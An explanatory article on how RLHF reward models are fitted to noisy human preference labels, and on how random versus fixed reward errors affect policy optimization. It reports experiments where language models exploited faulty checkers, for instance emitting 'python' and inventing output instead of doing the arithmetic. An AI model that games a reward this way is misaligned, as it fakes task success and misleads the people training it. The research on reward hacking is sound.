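# Reward Models as Fixed Stand-Ins for Noisy Raters: Whether Fitting Removes Label Noise and What Errors It Leaves

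## How human ratings become a fixed scoring function

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on human judgments of their output. Developers use it when nobody can write a rule that separates good responses from bad ones, such as when judging the tone of an answer or the quality of a summary. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied it to a pretrained language model at OpenAI in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, described the version that became standard.

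The standard procedure has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example responses that people wrote. They then collect human comparisons of the model's own responses and use them to fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, they train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores higher. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. People supply the data for the first two stages, but the reward model alone does the scoring in the third.

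### One post, two summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a model to summarize Reddit posts. One of their examples is short enough to follow through the whole procedure. A 20-year-old man writes that he is about to go on his first ever date, a trip to the beach with someone he met at a festival, and asks for tips. Summary A, which he wrote himself, mentions a first date after three years in a relationship and describes him as terrified. Summary B, written by a model, leaves out his nerves and mentions that the two met a few days ago. Both include his question about what to bring and do.

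A rater reads the post and picks the better summary. A rater who cares about the post's mood may pick A, while one who checks facts may pick B, because the three-year relationship is an aside in the original and, by the poster's account, involved no dating. The same rater might choose differently on another day.

The dataset records which summary the rater chose and which the rater rejected, but usually not how close the choice was. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe training an early assistant at Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They let crowdworkers mark the strength of a preference, but then dropped the weakest preferences and treated all the others as binary labels of equal weight.

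The mean preference is the probability that a randomly chosen rater, on a random occasion, prefers A to B. Label noise is the part of the recorded judgment that would change if the same rater judged again or another rater judged instead.

### From comparisons to scores

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model, remove the final layer that predicts the next word, and attach a layer that outputs one number. Write r(x, y) for the number that response y receives on prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, connects these scores to choices:

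P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns a difference in scores into the probability that a rater prefers A. Equal scores give 50 percent, a lead of one point gives about 73 percent, and a lead of two points gives about 88 percent. The difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds that the rater prefers A. Since only the difference enters the formula, adding ten points to every response's score would leave the probabilities unchanged, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. The zero point is therefore a convention, and Stiennon and colleagues set theirs so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

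Fitting means adjusting the network's weights to minimize a loss, averaged over all comparisons in the dataset:

loss = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

Suppose the network currently scores A one point above B. A label preferring A contributes a loss of 0.31, and a label preferring B contributes 1.31. The first label pushes the scores further apart. The second pushes them closer together, and does so more strongly because the network had given that choice a low probability.

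The resulting scores can track human choices closely on new comparisons of the same kind. Bai and colleagues checked how often the crowdworker had chosen the higher-scoring response at each size of score difference. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the logistic curve very well, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. This check covered responses similar to the training data, and they found significant failures at the much higher scores that optimization later reached.

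### Optimizing against the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights don't change. Bai and colleagues used this method, most often with n = 16, to produce some of the responses that their crowdworkers compared.

Policy-gradient training changes the policy itself. The policy generates a response, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes the response's word choices more probable if the score was better than expected and less probable if it was worse. Most published work uses proximal policy optimization (PPO), a variant that keeps each update small. After many rounds, the policy usually writes the kinds of beach-date summary that score well.

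Both methods move the output away from the starting policy, and researchers measure the distance with the KL divergence: the average, over responses from the new policy, of the log ratio between their new and old probabilities. For best-of-n it has a simple formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to about 1.8 for n = 16. In policy-gradient training developers usually subtract a penalty from the score to keep the distance down:

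R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π is the policy under training, π₀ the policy it started from, and β the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single type of response and to keep its responses close to those on which they trained the reward model. The second reason implies that the scores are less trustworthy for responses unlike those in training. Past some point, the score can keep rising while true quality falls, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

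### How often raters agree

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put typical agreement between human annotators at 60 to 75 percent, and Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite 76 percent for summarization. The 60 percent figure needs some care because Ziegler and colleagues, who reported agreeing with each other about that often, were picking the best of four responses. Random guesses would agree 25 percent of the time with four responses, compared with 50 percent with two.

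Three studies measured how often people agreed on which of two outputs was better. Ouyang and colleagues found 72.6 percent agreement among the labelers who produced their training data and 77.3 percent in a separate group. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained their labelers closely, found that labelers agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. Bai and colleagues, who let crowdworkers decide for themselves what counted as helpful, found only about 63 percent agreement between crowdworkers and Anthropic researchers.

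Newer figures are similar. *TaP* (2025), a paper on generating preference data automatically, reports human agreement approaching 80 percent on 300 samples. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Any two experts agreed 71.4 percent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 percent of the pairs. The pairs were hard to judge by design, because the team kept only the two best reports for each question. Agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life.

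Some of the disagreement comes from raters being inconsistent with themselves. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68 percent). The rate was 74 percent where they had first called one response much better and 59 percent where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a change. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also reports inconsistency, in a larger sample. In PRISM, a widely used dataset of ratings, the median annotator gave conflicting scores to more than half of their own pairs of similar prompts, though part of that inconsistency may be a reasonable response to real differences between the prompts.

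The rate at which raters agree can understate the share of labels that are right, if the right label is the one most raters would choose. If a fraction p of raters prefers the more popular response in a pair, two raters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 73 percent then means that a single label goes against the majority between 16 and 27 percent of the time. The figure is 16 percent if all pairs are equally hard, and 27 percent if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

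Lv and colleagues treat their 71.4 percent agreement rate as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels, but a model that always picked the majority's favorite would match a single expert at least that often, and up to about 83 percent of the time. The agreement rate therefore doesn't rule out a reward model that is more consistent with the mean preference than an individual rater is. Coste and colleagues imitate human disagreement by flipping 25 percent of otherwise clean labels. Two raters with that error rate would agree only 62.5 percent of the time, which is at the low end of measured agreement rates.

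Agreement between raters also does not reveal the mistakes they share. Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work. An error like this raises agreement, and collecting more labels from the same people would not expose it.

### Why a model replaces the raters

Optimization requires far more judgments than people can supply. Ziegler and colleagues collected between 5,000 and 60,000 human comparisons for their main tasks, then ran two million training episodes, each producing a response that had to be scored. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank responses to about 33,000 prompts, then trained the policy on 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

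Best-of-n can require even more scores. Coste and colleagues fitted reward models to 46,000 comparisons, which were labelled by a larger reward model standing in for people. They then used the fitted models to score up to 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, a total of 12.5 million responses, or about 270 for every labelled comparison. At one minute per response, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about a century to judge them. Generating and scoring them took roughly 700 hours on a single high-end graphics processor.

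Speed and cost are also reasons to score outputs with a reward model instead of human raters. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a smaller contract for human preference data as costing around $500,000, with deliveries in weekly batches. A training run needs its next scores immediately. Lambert adds that the balance between human and AI-generated preferences in the latest models is unknown, so the newest reward models may be trained on fewer human labels than the classic accounts suggest.

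Some developers go back to the raters during a project. In one variant, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting labels during policy training and refitted the reward model 19 times. Bai and colleagues updated theirs roughly once a week for about five weeks. Between updates, however, the policy trains against a fixed function.

That function is deterministic. In the usual design, the network represents the prompt and response as numbers, and the score is a weighted sum of those numbers, with no random step in the calculation. Summary A therefore gets the same score every time it is submitted, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers, whereas a thousand raters would have disagreed about it. If the score is too high, it is too high by the same amount each time.

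A trained reward model always gives the same response to the same prompt the same score, but chance still enters elsewhere. The policy samples its responses, and the reward model itself depends partly on random choices made in training. Coste and colleagues trained sets of five reward models on identical data, varying only the random starting weights of the output layer and the order of the examples. The resulting models differed enough for their disagreement to serve as a warning sign.

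Some current systems use a language model that writes its verdict as text instead of outputting a number. Lv and colleagues use one to grade reports against a list of criteria, and *PrivacyAlign* (2026) trains one on human annotations to compare pairs of responses. If such a model samples its words, the same response can receive different verdicts on different calls.

An ordinary reward model gives the same response the same score every time, whereas human ratings vary. According to one argument, that variation is useful. Raters disagree with one another and with their own earlier judgments, so a bad response that appeals only to one rater, or only in one exact wording, would earn little on average. The noise would then smooth out narrow peaks in the reward that an optimizer might otherwise climb. Replacing the raters with a fixed function raises the questions of whether fitting removes the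 noise in their labels and whether the reward model adds errors of its own.

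## What rater noise does to an optimizer, and what a fixed error does

The smoothing argument depends on a brittle exploit appealing to only a few raters, or only on some occasions, so that most of its ratings are low. It also requires that the optimizer follow the average of many ratings rather than the single highest one, and that averaging favor a response most raters like a little over one that a few love. Concluding that a reward model loses this protection requires assuming further that a function that returns the same score every time cannot represent the average rating.

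That assumption is wrong in general, because a function can be perfectly repeatable and still equal the average opinion of a thousand people. The confusion comes from using "noise" for both stable differences between raters and random error within each rating. Stable differences help determine the average rating. Redrawn noise, meaning random error that takes a new value at every rating, doesn't change the average and only makes it harder to measure.

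### Stable differences between raters

Suppose a rater approves a summary whenever its tone is warmer than some personal threshold. The rater's approval jumps from 0 to 1 at that threshold, so an optimizer learns nothing from small changes in warmth that don't cross it, while a tiny change that does cross it raises approval as much as a complete rewrite could. Now suppose there are a thousand such raters, whose thresholds on a ten-point warmth scale are normally distributed with mean 5 and standard deviation 1. About 16 percent of them approve at a warmth of 4, half at 5 and 84 percent at 6, so their average approval rises gradually with warmth.

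Nothing in this example is random, since each rater would repeat the same verdict tomorrow. A single rater whose threshold varies with mood would produce the same slope over many occasions. If the thresholds follow a logistic distribution instead of a normal distribution, the slope is exactly the σ curve of the Bradley-Terry model.

Averaging affects exploits the same way. Suppose a pun on an obscure television show is worth 10 points to 3 percent of raters and nothing to the rest, so it adds 0.3 to the mean rating. An opening compliment worth 1 point to 60 percent of raters adds 0.6. An optimizer trained on one fan of the show would favor the pun, but an optimizer that follows the mean gains twice as much from the compliment. A fixed reward model that fits the mean perfectly adds the same 0.3 and 0.6 at every query, so it keeps all of the smoothing.

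Comparisons shrink the pun's advantage further, because a fan can cast only one vote, however strong the preference. If a response with the pun competes against an otherwise identical one without it, and everyone except the fans is indifferent and votes at random, the pun wins 51.5 percent of the votes, a lead of 0.06 in Bradley-Terry score. The compliment wins about 64 percent, a lead of 0.57, assuming that one rating point shifts a rater's odds as much as one point of score does.

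Averaging shrinks a narrow peak only in proportion to its share of the raters, so a trick worth 100 points to the same 3 percent would still beat the compliment five to one. A rating scale with a maximum rules that out, as does a comparison in which each rater gets one vote. Averaging also doesn't protect against the compliment, which is a broad exploit if it makes the response no better. When all raters share a weakness, averaging their scores doesn't reduce its effect.

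### Averaging over inputs

Researchers who defend image classifiers use averaging on purpose. An attacker can often alter a photograph so slightly that no person would notice and still make a neural network misidentify it. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, analyzed a defense that classifies many copies of the image, each with different random noise in its pixels, and returns the most common answer. They proved that no alteration smaller than a certain radius can change that answer:

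R = (s/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Here s is the standard deviation of the pixel noise, p_A is the share of noisy copies that receive the winning label, and p_B is the share that receive the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on the bell curve. With s = 0.5 and shares of 90 and 10 percent, the radius is 0.64. More noise can increase the guaranteed radius, but it also obscures the image. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the smoothed classifier was 67 percent accurate with s = 0.25 and 44 percent with s = 1.0.

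The method works because a smoothed score cannot change abruptly. In one dimension, smoothing shrinks a peak of height 1 to about 0.04 if the peak is a tenth of a standard deviation wide, but only to 0.95 if it is four standard deviations wide.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem covers any base classifier, whether its output is deterministic or random. The guarantee comes from perturbing the input, and random outputs alone don't provide it. Repeatability and smoothness are therefore separate properties, and a reward model that always gives the same input the same score may or may not be smooth.

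When a thousand raters judge one summary, they all read the same words, so averaging their ratings smooths over differences between readers but not over changes in wording. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) defines smoothing broadly enough to cover both cases, as averaging a function over any chosen distribution. The paper averages over training labels.

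The distribution being averaged over determines which exploits the average protects against. Replacing 5 percent of the raters can change an approval rate by at most 5 percentage points, so averaging over raters guards against exploits that depend on who is rating. It doesn't guarantee protection against exploits that depend on exact phrasing, because all the raters might fall for one sentence but not for a close paraphrase. The smoothing argument therefore needs separate support for its claim about responses that appeal "only in one exact wording."

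Policy-gradient training averages over wordings to some extent, because it maximizes the average score of the responses the policy samples. If a phrase raises the score only in one exact wording, it raises the average only in proportion to how often the policy produces that wording. Because this averaging comes from the policy's sampling, it happens with both human raters and reward models, and it weakens as the policy concentrates on fewer responses.

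An optimizer also differs from an attacker who alters one image once, because it makes many attempts and learns from each result. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) addresses a related difficulty in game-playing agents whose observations have noise added to them. An attacker who watches the game can base each new disturbance on how the agent reacted to earlier noise, so the proof for single images fails. The paper gives a new proof that guarantees a minimum total reward when the total size of the disturbances is limited. The same difficulty arises in RLHF, because noise no longer averages out neutrally when a search reacts to individual noisy results. The guarantee does not carry over, because it covers corrupted observations rather than corrupted scores.

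### What redrawn noise costs

Noise that is redrawn for each rating doesn't change the average effect of the pun (0.3 points) or the compliment (0.6 points), but it means an optimizer needs many ratings to detect either one. If single ratings have a standard deviation of 3 points around their mean, the difference between two averages of n ratings each has a standard error of 3√(2/n). For the pun's effect to equal two standard errors, the optimizer needs about 800 ratings of responses with the pun and 800 without it. The compliment requires about 200 of each. With a noise-free score, a single comparison is enough to detect either difference.

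The delay depends only on the size of the effect, so it is longer for the pun than for the compliment. This resembles the protection claimed in the smoothing argument, but a real improvement that adds 0.3 points, such as a corrected date, would also take 800 ratings.

A long training run overcomes the delay anyway. If 1 percent of the responses in Ziegler and colleagues' two million training episodes had contained the pun, the optimizer would have received 20,000 scores for responses with it, and an effect of 0.3 would have been about 14 standard errors. With 5,000 live ratings, only 50 would be for responses with the pun, and the same effect would be less than one standard error. Noise in the live ratings would then hide the pun's effect from the optimizer, but mainly because there are so few ratings.

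Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, work out the effect of noise on REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm. REINFORCE samples K responses and averages the following quantity over them:

r(x, y) · ∇ log π(y|x)

The second factor is the direction in which to adjust the policy's weights to make response y more probable, and the score determines how far to go. If each score has a random error with mean zero and variance v, independent of the response, each error moves the weights too far or not far enough. These effects cancel on average, so the expected gradient equals the noise-free one (their Theorem 2). When each response receives one score at the end, the noise adds at most v·W²/K to the variance of the estimate, where W² is the average squared length of ∇ log π(y|x). Using four times as many responses cuts that bound to a quarter.

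A fixed error does not cancel. Write b(x, y) for the gap between the score a response gets and the score it should get, and B for the average of b over the policy's responses. Timor and colleagues show in their Proposition 2 that the expected squared error of the gradient estimate is

V/K + ‖∇B‖²

where V is the variance from a single response. The first term shrinks as K grows, while the second stays the same however many responses the policy samples. A gap that is equal for all responses has no gradient and does no harm. The harm comes from gaps that differ between responses, because ∇B points toward the overrated ones.

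The same analysis applies to the choice between many cheap, noisy ratings and fewer accurate ones. Suppose a developer improves accuracy by averaging ratings from several independent raters. Ten raters cost ten times as much as one and cut the variance to a tenth, so for a given budget they add the same noise to the gradient either way. Rating ten responses once each is then at least as good as rating one response ten times, and it covers more responses. This assumes that the raters' errors cancel. If cheap raters share a bias, that bias becomes part of B, and hiring more of them does not remove it.

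### When the algorithm rescales the rewards

Many current training methods do not satisfy the conditions of Theorem 2. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Noise changes the standard deviation as well as the rewards. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) point out in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* that rewards with the same average can therefore produce different average updates, so GRPO lacks the exact unbiasedness of REINFORCE.

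In simple cases the distortion changes the size of the update more than its direction. If the true scores in a large group have a standard deviation of 1 point and each rating adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, GRPO divides by about 3.2 instead of 1, which shrinks the useful signal to roughly a third of its noise-free size.

A checker that awards 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one can err only by scoring right answers too low and wrong answers too high, so its errors do not average to zero for either kind. If it randomly accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of right ones, a right answer earns on average only 1 − a − b more than a wrong one, instead of 1 more. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gradient is multiplied by this factor, and that dividing by the group's standard deviation then shrinks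 or enlarges it by an amount that depends on the prompt. With a at 10 percent and b at 20 percent, the paper's formula leaves 70 percent of the gradient on a prompt that the policy solves half the time, and about 45 percent on one that it solves 5 percent of the time.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues find that the effect of this type of noise depends on the sign of 1 − a − b. If it is positive, the policy can still learn the task fully, but more slowly. If it is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, the policy learns the wrong answers.

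A KL penalty changes this conclusion, because noise weakens the reward but not the penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the policy settles at a lower success rate, however long training lasts. If the algorithm does not divide by the standard deviation, error rates of 10 and 20 percent have the same average effect as raising the penalty's strength β by 43 percent. Redrawn noise can therefore restrain an optimizer in the long run as well as at the start. But it holds back good and bad changes alike, and a developer can get that restraint with a noise-free reward model by raising β.

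### Training runs with corrupted rewards

Several teams have tested these predictions by deliberately corrupting rewards. They mostly use tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, so that they can train on a faulty reward and measure the result with a correct one. Researchers call this setting reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, ran the most direct comparison of redrawn and fixed errors. They trained two language models on arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, with a checker that made one type of mistake at a time. Before training, the models solved 20.6 and 16.2 percent of problems in a single attempt. After training they solved the following percentages of new problems:

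| Checker's mistake | Redrawn or fixed | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | Redrawn | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | Redrawn | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | Fixed | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | Fixed | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | Fixed | 0.6 | 2.0 |

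Randomly accepting half the wrong answers lowered the models' scores by 3 and 6 points, while accepting every answer that contained a particular word lowered them by between 21 and 92 points. The effect depended on the word because each one reinforced different behavior. A model rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then did mostly correct arithmetic, but once every response contained it, every response received full reward and the model had nothing left to learn from. A model rewarded for "python" wrote code-like text and made up the output instead of doing the arithmetic.

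The checker's overall error rate poorly predicted how much it harmed training. One checker rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. This only delayed training, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. In another run, Egashira and colleagues changed the checker that accepted answers close to the right one so that it accepted close answers on only one side. It made fewer mistakes at first, but training ended worse, apparently because the reward pushed the model toward consistent overestimates or underestimates.

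A fixed error also has no effect until the policy produces an output that the error affects. An instruction-tuned Qwen model trained with a checker that wrongly rewarded "python" never wrote the word during training, and it learned as well as it did with a correct checker. Other rewarded phrases faded because they were rare to begin with and usually appeared in wrong answers.

In a follow-up experiment, Egashira and colleagues made the checker reward "python" only some of the time. When it did so 80 percent of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50 percent, the models stopped exploiting the word and learned almost normally. By analogy, a trick that can ruin the policy when it fools every rater may do little harm when it fools only half of them.

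The likely reason is that the mean reward changed. A correct answer always earned 1 point, while "python" with a wrong answer earned 0.5 on average. The policy-gradient analysis suggests that a deterministic checker that gave half a point for "python" should discourage it about as well. Egashira and colleagues did not test this because they allowed only rewards of 0 and 1.

Other experiments with redrawn noise mostly found modest losses. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B to write short programs. Each time a prompt came up, they randomly decided whether to invert the test results for its whole group of responses. Scores stayed within 1 percentage point of clean training when they inverted up to 20 percent of groups and within about 2 points at 30 percent, but fell substantially at 40 percent. The confidence intervals are wide enough that the loss at 20 percent could be nearly 3 points.

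Inverting a whole group is a fairly mild form of noise because it exactly reverses the update, which then cancels against a clean group's update. When Plesner and colleagues instead flipped 10 percent of individual test results, the final score was 0.852, compared with 0.884 for clean training. They also replaced the tests with a language model that judged the code and whose mistakes depended on the program. With a small judge, the final score was 0.652, even though the scores the judge gave kept rising. They ran each judge once.

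In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped the rewards for 40 percent of mathematics questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0 percent on a standard test, compared with 75.9 percent with clean rewards. They flipped the rewards for all responses to a question together, but the affected questions shared no feature that the policy could learn to exploit. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when they flipped the rewards for 30 percent of questions.

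El Mansouri and colleagues report larger losses from redrawn flips. With 10 percent of wrong answers accepted and 20 percent of right ones rejected, Qwen3-4B's score on a mathematics test fell from 52.2 to 39.5 percent, while Llama-3.2-3B's fell by less than 2 points. They trained with a KL penalty, for a fixed number of passes through the data, and without the usual limit on the size of each update. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) note that restoring that limit recovered about 6 points in a short test, so part of the loss may come from the training setup.

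Wrong answer keys are another type of fixed error, because the same question has the same wrong answer every time. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that models trained on truly incorrect answers scored 8 to 10 percent worse on mathematics than models trained on clean data. Earlier work had reported almost no loss, but Zhu and Kang showed that many of its supposedly wrong answers were right. Human annotation errors in a database-query task lowered performance by 5 to 12 percent. These losses are serious but far from the collapse that "python" caused, because the policy can use a rewarded word on every question but can't reuse one question's wrong answer on the next.

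A loss of only 10 percent from entirely wrong answers suggests that some models can improve even when the reward gives them little information. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which completely random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a well-known mathematics test by 21 points, compared with 29 points for correct rewards. The model may have seen the test problems before. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained the same model on newly generated arithmetic, where correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards gave unstable results, and inverted rewards quickly destroyed performance. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that tolerance of bad rewards depends on how well the model already suits the task. Since 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a Qwen model, other models probably tolerate noise less well than reported. Egashira and colleagues' comparison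 is less affected because they generated new problems and trained models from two families.

Developers who know the rates of random error can undo much of the damage by subtracting a from each reward and dividing by 1 − a − b, where a is the rate at which wrong answers are marked right and b is the rate at which right answers are marked wrong. This restores the correct average reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) introduced random errors at rates of 10 and 20 percent and found that such corrections brought results close to those with clean rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues applied their correction to existing reward models, after converting the scores to right-or-wrong verdicts, and gained up to 6.7 points.

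Once the algorithm has subtracted the group average, the correction behind that gain only multiplies every reward by the same number. This strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty but cannot change which of two responses ranks higher, so a response that the reward model overrates stays overrated. The gain is therefore not evidence that a reward model's fixed errors behave like random ones. Gupta and Joshi found no test of these corrections against an error that the policy had learned to exploit.

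### Picking one winner from a thousand

Policy-gradient training averages over many scored responses, while best-of-n sampling selects only the response with the highest score. Suppose the policy generates 1,000 responses to one prompt, and their true quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is the response's quality plus an independent error, which also has a standard deviation of 1.

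The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top-scoring response scores about 4.6. Because quality and error have the same variance, each contributes half of a high score on average. The top-scoring response therefore has a quality of about 2.3, while the best response in the batch has a quality of about 3.2.

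If a reward model produced the scores, it will return 4.6 every time the winner is resubmitted. Fresh human raters whose errors average to zero would rate the winner about 2.3, showing that 4.6 was too high.

Live ratings alone do not prevent the bad choice. If 1,000 people each rate one response, with errors of the same standard deviation, the winner again receives about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3, because the search selects for ratings that happen to be too high as well as for good responses. Redrawn noise helps only if someone collects more ratings and averages them. With 25 fresh ratings per response, or 25,000 in total, the error in each average falls to 0.2 and the winner is worth about 3.2, close to the best available. Scoring each response 25 times with the same reward model does not help, because the model repeats the same error each time.

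In this example, a larger search never makes the result worse. The highest-scoring of a million responses would have a score of about 6.9 and a true value of about 3.4. Overoptimization requires a different distribution of errors, such as one with rare but very large errors.

Suppose instead that the reward model scores quality perfectly, except that it adds 10 points to the 1 response in 200 that contains the pun. A best-of-16 search usually includes no puns, and the response it picks has a quality of about 1.6 on average. A best-of-1,000 search includes about five and picks the best of those, a worse response that scores about 11 but has a quality of about 1.1.

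With human raters, the pun would usually lose, even without averaging. If only 3 percent of raters enjoy it and each response gets one rating, a fan rates a punning response, and that response wins, in about one search out of seven. The other searches find the best response, so the average winner is worth about 2.8. Averaging over many raters would cut the pun's bonus to 0.3, and the search would almost always find the best response. A reward model fitted to the mean would do as well, but with a model that had memorized a single fan's rating, the search would select the pun almost every time.

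## When fitting averages the noise away

Suppose that 90 percent of raters prefer summary A to summary B, and that a developer asks 1,000 of them to compare the two. About 900 labels favor A and 100 favor B. If the reward model scores A higher by a gap d, its average loss on these labels is

−0.9 log σ(d) − 0.1 log σ(−d)

The slope of this expression is σ(d) − 0.9, so the loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.9, which gives a gap of log(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20. Beyond that gap, the 100 dissenting labels pull the scores together more strongly than the other 900 push them apart. For any pair with mean preference p, the same calculation gives a gap of log(p/(1 − p)).

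One label in ten goes against the majority here, but the fitted gap matches the mean preference exactly and always puts A first. A reward model can therefore be more accurate than the labels it learned from. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists the logistic loss used here among the losses that recover the mean preference. The hinge loss, another common choice for training classifiers, recovers only which response is more popular.

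The calculation assumes that the pair has many labels and that the network can set this gap without changing any others, but neither is true of real reward models.

### How pairs with one label share information

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that each response in a typical dataset appears in only one comparison. N responses then produce only N/2 labels, but estimating N separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of N log N. Public chatbot rankings have far more comparisons per item. One cited in the paper ranked 130 models from 1.7 million comparisons, more than 26,000 per model.

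If a network could score each response independently, a single label preferring A to B would push the gap between their scores up without limit, because the loss would keep falling as the gap grew. This doesn't happen because the network computes every score from features of the text, using the same weights. When the score is a weighted sum of features, fitting is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

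Suppose raters compare 400 pairs of summaries, each pair for a different post, and the only relevant difference within a pair is that one summary opens with a compliment. One rater labels each pair, and 256 of the 400 raters choose the summary with the compliment. A single label is weak evidence about its own pair, but the reward model fits one weight for the compliment to all 400 labels, and the best value for that weight is log(256/144), or 0.58. The 64 percent share has a standard error of 2.4 points, which is as precise as asking 400 raters about one pair, provided the compliment is equally appealing on every post.

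Sun and colleagues prove that this pooling also works for neural networks. The predicted preference probabilities converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons n grows, provided that the true scores vary smoothly with the features and training comes close to minimizing the loss. Ignoring logarithmic factors, their error bound shrinks like n^(−s/(s + d)), where s measures smoothness and d is the number of features. With s = 2, halving the bound takes four times as many comparisons if there are two features, and 2⁵¹ times as many if there are 100. Language models represent text with thousands of features, so the theorem shows that pooling works with enough comparisons, but not how well it works on real datasets.

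In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this directly, using the individual labels behind two datasets in which several people had judged each pair. They trained reward models with 8 billion parameters on every individual label and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. A model that matched each pair's mean preference would give its favored response a probability near 100 percent when annotators agreed and near 50 percent when they split. On one dataset, MultiPref, the model's average probability for its favored response was only 67 percent when no annotator had opposed the majority's choice. The gaps between its scores for the two responses were similar on pairs that split the annotators.

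These models had learned averages over large groups of similar-looking pairs, so they didn't capture which individual pairs were controversial. Training on all the labels did move the model in the predicted direction. When Zhang and colleagues used only the majority's choice for each pair, the 67 percent rose to 79 percent. A dataset larger than MultiPref, which has about 10,000 pairs, might allow finer distinctions.

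### What random flips do to the scores

The simplest kind of label noise reverses each label with the same probability f, whatever the pair. A label then favors A either because the rater preferred A and the label survived, or because the rater preferred B and the label flipped. The mean preference p becomes

p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = f + (1 − 2f)p

With 25 percent of labels flipped, a 0.90 preference for A becomes 0.70, and the reward gap that minimizes the loss falls from 2.20 to 0.85. A still scores higher, as it would at any flip rate below 50 percent. But a flip rate of f multiplies every preference's distance from 50 percent by 1 − 2f, so measuring a small preference equally well takes about 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many labels. That is 4 times as many at 25 percent flips and 25 times as many at 40 percent.

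Errors that depend on where a response appears on the screen reduce to the same case. Suppose raters never err when the better response is on the left but err half the time when it is on the right, and the better response is on the left in 80 percent of pairs. Nishimori and colleagues show that this is equivalent to flipping 10 percent of all labels. This holds only if the pairs look alike whichever side the better response is on. It fails for an annotator who favors GPT-4's answers regardless of quality, because a reward model can learn to recognize GPT-4's style. Nishimori and colleagues nevertheless give this annotator as an example.

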